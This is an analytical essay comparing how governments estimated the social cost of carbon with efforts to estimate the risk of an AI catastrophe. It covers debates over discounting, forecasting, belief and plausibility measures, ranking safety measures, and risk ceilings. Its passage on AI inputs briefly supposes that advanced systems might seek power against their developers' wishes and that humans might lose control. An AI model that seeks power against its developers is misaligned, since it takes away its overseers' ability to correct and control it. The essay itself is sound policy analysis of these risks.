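The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) dates federal use of social cost of carbon estimates to 2008. In 2007, a federal appeals court had ruled that the benefit of cutting carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". At first, each agency chose its own estimate. A 2009 fuel-economy rule used $33 a tonne for global damage and $2 for damage to the United States, in 2007 dollars.

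The Obama administration then set up an interagency group with a common method. The group ran three models with the same growth projections, climate sensitivity distribution and discount rates. For a tonne emitted in 2010, at a 3% discount rate, the models still gave about $28, $30 and $6, in 2007 dollars, because they converted warming into economic losses differently. The group averaged the results, so agencies now had the same figures even though the highest estimate was five times the lowest.

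All the figures in the next table are for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020.

| Official estimate | Value | Dollars of | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $26 | 2007 | 3% | World |
| Obama, 2016 | $42 | 2007 | 3% | World |
| Trump, first term | about $7 | 2018 | 3% | United States |
| Trump, first term | about $1 | 2018 | 7% | United States |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | 2020 | 3% | World |
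| Biden, 2023 | $190 | 2020 | 2% | World |

The same three models produced every figure from 2016 to 2021. Leaving out harm to other countries cut the estimate to about a seventh, and using a 7% discount rate cut it severalfold again. The 2021 figure of $51 was the 2016 figure of $42 adjusted for inflation. Summaries often omit these details. The journalist Lisa Friedman gives $42, less than $5 and $190 for the three administrations without saying which year's dollars they are. Policy Interns' *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) gives $3 to $5 for Trump's first term.

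The group also published results at other discount rates. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a critic of the metric, quotes an Obama-era range of $26 to $95 for a tonne emitted in 2050. The same three models produced both figures, $26 at a discount rate of 5% and $95 at 2.5%.

The rise to $190 was different because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced the models as well as lowering the discount rate. Both sets of results include a 2.5% rate, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. At that rate, the older models gave $76 and the newer ones $120, so new science and economics raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4, or roughly two-thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale. This split is approximate because the EPA also changed its discounting method.

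In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group by executive order. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), a White House memorandum of 5 May, says the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate. It tells agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more, and not to put a money value on emissions even where courts require agencies to quantify them. Clark expects the exceptions to be "few to none". In June the EPA proposed repealing limits on power-plant emissions, using an analysis that put no price on the climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). The government appears not to have published a new official figure by late 2026.

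The memorandum defends this by listing eight uncertainties and arguing that highly uncertain dollar figures mislead people when presented beside more concrete costs. Its list begins with whether human emissions are changing the climate at all and ends with the choice of discount rate. Scientists have overwhelming evidence that emissions warm the planet, but no amount of evidence could settle how much to care about people in 2126. Leaving the damage out doesn't avoid that question, because a sum of costs and benefits then counts the damage as zero.

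### Are the inputs arbitrary?

The economist Robert Pindyck made the best-known academic attack on these models in 2013, calling their precision illusory. He argued that some inputs, above all the discount rate, are arbitrary but enormously affect the result, so a modeller can obtain almost any social cost of carbon. He also objected that the formulas for damage at high temperatures have no real basis in theory or data, and that one can learn almost nothing from the models about a climate catastrophe, which may matter most.

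Economists who use the models reply that governments can't avoid pricing carbon, because any limit on emissions implies a price, and that using a model at least requires people to write down how they got theirs. Nordhaus's experiment with Stern's discounting is a good example, since without a model it would have been much harder for the two to find out why they disagreed. This is a good defence of using models to locate disputes, but a weaker defence of any single figure.

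"Arbitrary" is also too strong a word for the discount rate. People have reasons for the rates they choose, and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus made experts seem more divided than they were, because both men's views were towards the edges of the profession. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje published a survey of about 200 specialists in 2018. Their median recommended long-term rate was 2%. More than three-quarters found that rate acceptable, and more than nine in ten accepted some rate between 1% and 3%.

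But the agreed range still allows a sevenfold difference, because $100 of harm in 100 years is worth $37 today at a 1% discount rate and $5 at 3%. Respondents often accepted the same overall rate while disagreeing about its parts. Voters who care either more or less about the distant future than the surveyed economists do aren't obliged to accept their recommendations.

Pindyck's point about damage is harder to answer. How much damage 5 °C of warming would do is a factual question, but the available evidence comes from much smaller temperature changes.

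### Sorting the inputs to an AI estimate

One way to separate the two kinds of input is to ask whether people who agreed on every past and future fact could still disagree about an input. They would agree about climate sensitivity, but they could still disagree about the discount rate or about whether American policy should count the damage from a flood in Bangladesh.

Most inputs to the probability of an AI catastrophe are factual in this sense, including how fast AI improves, how much it helps an attacker, and whether advanced systems would seek power against their developers' wishes. Progress in AI is the closest to climate sensitivity, since people can measure it repeatedly and in several ways. Alignment difficulty is factual too, but researchers have no equivalent of the heat balance to convert a laboratory result into a value for it. The lines of evidence about it may not be independent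 either. Experiments on today's language models mostly use systems built in similar ways, and researchers often design the experiments with the theoretical arguments in mind. Combining the experiments and the arguments as if they were independent could therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

The chance that humans would permanently lose control after a serious failure looks more like the damage from 5 °C of warming. It has a true answer, but assessors must extrapolate far beyond anything they have observed. The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on this kind of step in his form.

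Value choices enter mainly through what counts as a catastrophe and how bad it would be. Carlsmith thought his sixth premise was largely a matter of ethics. Official and expert definitions also contain value choices, though less obvious ones. If the two halves of each threshold are treated as equally bad, California's 50 deaths or $1 billion implies $20 million per death, and the Delphi study's million deaths or $100 billion implies $100,000, a 200-fold difference. Neither text proposes such an exchange rate, but an assessor who adds deaths and money together needs one.

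Discounting greatly affects the estimated size of the loss from extinction, though not its probability. At 1.4% a year, a harm 1,000 years away counts for about a millionth of the same harm today, while at 0.1% it counts for more than a third. A shared method could leave discounting out if assessors estimated only probabilities. If they also had to estimate expected harm, as under the European code, which requires both probability and severity, the method would have to set a rate or let each assessor state one.

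How governments and companies will respond is an awkward factual input, because people who read the risk estimate may change that response. Climate scientists handle this by estimating outcomes separately for different emissions paths. Sherwood and colleagues calculated the chance of passing roughly 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by late this century on each path, without estimating how likely the world was to follow it. The chance was 17% with deep emissions cuts, 83% on an intermediate path and more than 99% on the highest-emissions path. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel similarly gave separate risks for slow and rapid AI progress. Assessors could do the same for policy, with one estimate for a world that restricts dangerous systems and another for a world that doesn't, and leave readers to judge which world they are in.

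## Agreeing on priorities or decisions without agreeing on the probability

People can sometimes act together without agreeing on an estimate. Governments signed the Paris climate agreement without first agreeing on a social cost of carbon. Some researchers hope for something similar with AI. They accept that estimates of catastrophe risk may stay far apart and look for agreement on other questions, such as how strong the evidence is, which measures would help most, or what to do.

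### The case against using the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to make AI policy without using probability estimates of existential risk. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a tested theory or a good track record, but that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

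Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among a reference class of similar drivers, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

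Theory can help make up for missing cases of large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and use them to estimate the frequency of large ones, much as seismologists do with earthquakes. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which nobody has an equally reliable theory.

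A good record on ordinary questions can't show whether a forecaster's 1% should really be one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event. G does too, but never answers below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, in which every true probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that F would outscore G.

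The figure of a hundred million depends heavily on the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, and all the events had true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Researchers could therefore test people's skill at judging rare events in general, but because of the reference class problem, they still wouldn't know whether that skill carried over to judging the risk of extinction from AI.

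Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They warn that later forecasters may start from published medians and adjust them only slightly. The range of estimates would then narrow without any new evidence, which is a risk for any shared method that shows assessors earlier answers.

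The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 forecasting tournament, had commented on a draft of their essay. Six weeks after it came out, he defended stated probabilities in general terms in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He argued that policymakers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. When Congress holds a hearing on extinction risk, for instance, it assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. In his view, people can use published figures to say whether they are more or less worried than a known group, and researchers can track the figures over time, as economists do with expected inflation.

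One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports him. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They cite this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if she had called herself an optimist without giving the number, nobody would have known how likely she thought a catastrophe was.

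Karger says researchers don't yet know how to get good estimates of very small probabilities. He hopes familiar comparisons will help, and tried one on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000. The true figure for stings is about one in 50,000. Researchers could then move gradually to less familiar questions, such as deaths from lightning in fifty years' time, and see how well people estimate those.

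The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Karger concedes that there is little evidence so far that subjective forecasts of this kind help policymakers, who want reasons and not just a number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing, and they welcome forecasts of measurable AI progress. The numbers do seem to make a disagreement easier to discuss, as Karger argues, but they also seem too weak to justify a costly restriction by themselves, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

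### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn reports that Karger and his colleagues have since written that alternatives to a single probability deserve more weight. Lohn proposes one such alternative.

Lohn uses a six-sided die as an example. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

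| Question | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (belief) | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |
| How far is a star still possible? (plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two sides are certainly blank |

The gap between belief and plausibility, here 3/6, is ignorance. An expert on AI risk could similarly divide a total of 1 into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

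Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons.

| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 0.25 / 1 = 25% | 0.001 / 0.004 = 25% |

The expert with the first set of numbers claims to know everything relevant and thinks a one in four chance of catastrophe remains because the world is random. The second expert knows almost nothing. Suppose research turned a tenth of the total from ignorance into evidence against a catastrophe. The second expert's numbers would become [0.001, 0.103, 0.896], and the probability would fall to about 1%. If the same amount became evidence for a catastrophe instead, the probability would rise to 97%. A policymaker who heard only "25%" from both experts wouldn't know that research could greatly change the second estimate but, by the first expert's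 own account, couldn't change the first.

But the 25% in the second column depends on Lohn's formula. If we split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability is 49.9%. For the die, the same split would give 42% instead of 33%. People who agreed on all three numbers would still have to agree on how to turn them into a probability.

Lohn suggests that some disagreement about AI may come from imprecise language, and shows that the sceptical and worried forecasters of 2023 could have had the same belief. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have a belief of 0.05%, and their plausibilities (50% and 99.85%) would differ only by a factor of two.

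But anyone can do this with any two probabilities above zero, by choosing suitable amounts of ignorance. The disagreement also hasn't shrunk. The two values for evidence against a catastrophe, 0.4995 and 0.0015, differ by a factor of 333. The groups' odds differed by the same factor, as they must, because the odds are C / N and both groups now have the same C. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, and Lohn doesn't think their beliefs were really equal, since the worried group's arguments point to a high C and the sceptics' to a high N.

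Ignorance is itself hard to estimate. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have. That works for the die, which is known to have six sides, but nobody knows how much information the AI question requires. An expert who answers "half" is guessing how much they don't know, and that guess looks a lot like another prior.

Analysts who combine several experts' estimates face further choices. Lohn takes two experts, one 15% confident in a catastrophe and the other 20%, and tries different ways of treating the remaining 85% and 80%.

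| What the analyst does with the remainder | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it all as ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Counts it all as evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Counts it all as evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Counts it as evidence against, but trusts each expert only 30% | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
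| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule differ in how they handle conflict. When the analyst counts the whole remainder as evidence against, the conflict between the experts is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards this 0.29 and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule adds it to ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts have mostly read the same work, so logarithmic pooling, which behaves more like an average, probably suits them better.

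The same two answers can thus produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that people may be less accurate with these measures because they have less practice with them. He recommends a much simpler approach for policymakers, which is to keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and, separately, against it. This could help them see why two experts disagree. The full method would probably do less to bring the experts together, because it gives them more numbers to disagree about.

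### Agreeing on which measures help most

Two risk models can give very different totals and still rank safety measures in the same order. Jackson and colleagues think this agreement may matter more for decisions than whether either total is accurate.

Agreement on priorities is easiest to reach when the risk is a single chain of steps. Suppose one team puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both multiply the probabilities of the same steps. One measure would halve the probability of one step, a second would cut another step by 30%, and a third would cut another by 10%. Cutting any step by a given proportion cuts the total by the same proportion, so the measures reduce the first team's risk by 5, 3 and 1 percentage points, and the second team's by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Both teams rank the measures the same way, and would do so whatever values they gave the steps, as long as they agreed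 on the proportion by which each measure cuts its step.

The agreement can break down when disaster could happen in more than one way. In the next invented example, three teams add the risk from human misuse of AI to the risk from loss of control. They agree completely about what each measure does. The lower rows show how many percentage points each measure takes off the total.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
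|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from misuse | 1% | 0.09% | 9% |
| Risk from loss of control | 9% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Total risk | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Screening orders for dangerous materials (halves misuse) | 0.5 | **0.045** | **4.5** |
| Monitoring AI agents (cuts loss of control by 30%) | **2.7** | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Better emergency plans (cut both by 10%) | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Teams 1 and 3 have the same total but rank the measures in opposite orders, while Teams 2 and 3 rank them in the same order even though their totals differ by a factor of 100. So to agree on priorities, people need similar views on how the risk divides between routes, but they don't need to agree on the total. Agreeing on priorities may be hard for the groups who debated in 2023, because they divided the risk between these routes quite differently.

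A government also can't work out how much to spend from a ranking alone. Suppose a measure would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever that chance is above 0.02%, so someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% should both support it. If it costs $100 billion, the chance has to be above 2%, so only the second person should support it.

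### Looking for actions that survive many assumptions

Planners in other fields often have to act when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the right model, a situation known as deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this called robust decision making. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (2014), by Nidhi Kalra and colleagues, describes how planners using it reverse their normal practice of settling their assumptions and then choosing the best action. They start with possible actions and look for the assumptions that would make each one fail.

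The method has roughly five steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, the actions available and the things they are unsure of or disagree about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each action under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without saying how likely any combination is.
3. They look for the conditions under which an action misses its goals.
4. They change the action to cope with those conditions, or choose warning signs that would trigger a change of plan later, and test it again.
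5. Decision-makers compare the costs and remaining weaknesses of the best candidates.

Kalra and other researchers later applied this approach to the long-term investment plan of SEDAPAL, the water utility in Lima, Peru. The utility couldn't be sure how much water the city would need, how the climate would change or which projects it would manage to build. The researchers didn't need anyone to agree on a forecast of Lima's climate to find that the utility could provide a reliable supply without every project in the plan, and could save about a quarter of the investment, or roughly $600 million.

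The planners did need a model of how reservoirs and tunnels affect the water supply, and engineers understand that well. But people disagree about what measures against loss of control of AI would do. A model that leaves out a route to disaster also can't be used to test actions against that route.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea to AI less formally. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong. Their examples include funding research on risks, requiring companies to report harmful incidents, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems. They say some other policies fail this test, such as releasing powerful models openly. Open release would promote competition and help defenders if AI develops like earlier technologies, but it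 could make a superintelligent system harder to control. People with different expectations about AI therefore disagree about whether such a policy helps at all.

Some people with very different expectations about AI support the same measures. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. They all supported independent audits, more openness from AI companies, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI systems should not yet control critical infrastructure, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to speed up AI research. The essay grew out of a workshop where some of them had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few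 years and were surprised to find none.

Their long-term forecasts remained as far apart as before. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a compromise between the two outlooks could easily be internally inconsistent, because each rests on a different account of how technology changes society. They thought common ground on policy mattered more than agreeing on beliefs.

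By May 2026, the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on the measures that writers on both sides supported, such as audits and transparency, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

Measures that pass such a test also tend to have fairly small downsides, partly because of how Narayanan and Kapoor define the test. Their 2024 essay asks for policies that are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". One reader replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The two requirements can lead to different choices, both of which could be called robust. Suppose a mild measure does no harm and would prevent 20 units of harm if the danger is real, while a strict one does 1 unit of harm in any case but would prevent 100 if the danger is real. A government that accepts only harmless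 measures will choose the mild one. A government that wants to limit its worst possible regret will choose the strict one, because it could then end up at most 1 unit worse off than under the other measure, instead of 79.

### A ceiling needs an absolute number

Some decisions depend on the probability, as when a regulator allows an AI system only if its risk of catastrophe is below a fixed ceiling. Two assessors will reach the same verdict if their estimates are on the same side of the ceiling, even if those estimates are far apart. The table uses an invented ceiling of one in 10,000, or 0.01%.

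| Two estimates | Ratio | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 0.1% | 250 | Both too high |
| 77% and 0.4% | about 190 | Both too high |
| 0.001% and 0.00002% | 50 | Both acceptable |
| 1% and one in a million | 10,000 | Opposite |
| 0.012% and 0.008% | 1.5 | Opposite |

At this ceiling, eleven of the thirteen people who filled in Carlsmith's form would call the risk too high, including several who thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Their disagreement would matter much more if the ceiling were 1%. The first two pairs in the table would then disagree about whether the risk is too high, while the last pair would agree.

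The ceiling also has to specify a period. The sceptics' 0.1% and the worried group's 25% covered the years from 2023 to 2100. Spread evenly over that period, they come to about one in 77,000 and one in 270 a year. If the ceiling were one in 10,000 a year, the sceptics' estimate would fall below it and the worried group's would exceed it.

Assessors who report a range must know which part of it will decide whether a system is approved. Someone whose best guess is 0.005% but who thinks the risk could be as high as 0.5% would approve the system if they used the best guess and reject it if they used the upper end. Jackson and colleagues suggest that thresholds may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough to set priorities. Lohn's plausibility is a very cautious upper bound. It would put almost any poorly understood technology over the ceiling,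 because it counts all ignorance as possible danger.

Experience can't easily show whether a system's risk is below such a low ceiling. Even with no catastrophes, it would take about 30,000 comparable years of operation to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below one in 10,000. When estimates fall on both sides of the ceiling, the decision therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, so under their rule an unresolved dispute would leave the system in use. A regulator that required developers to prove their systems safe would reach the opposite decision from the same estimates.
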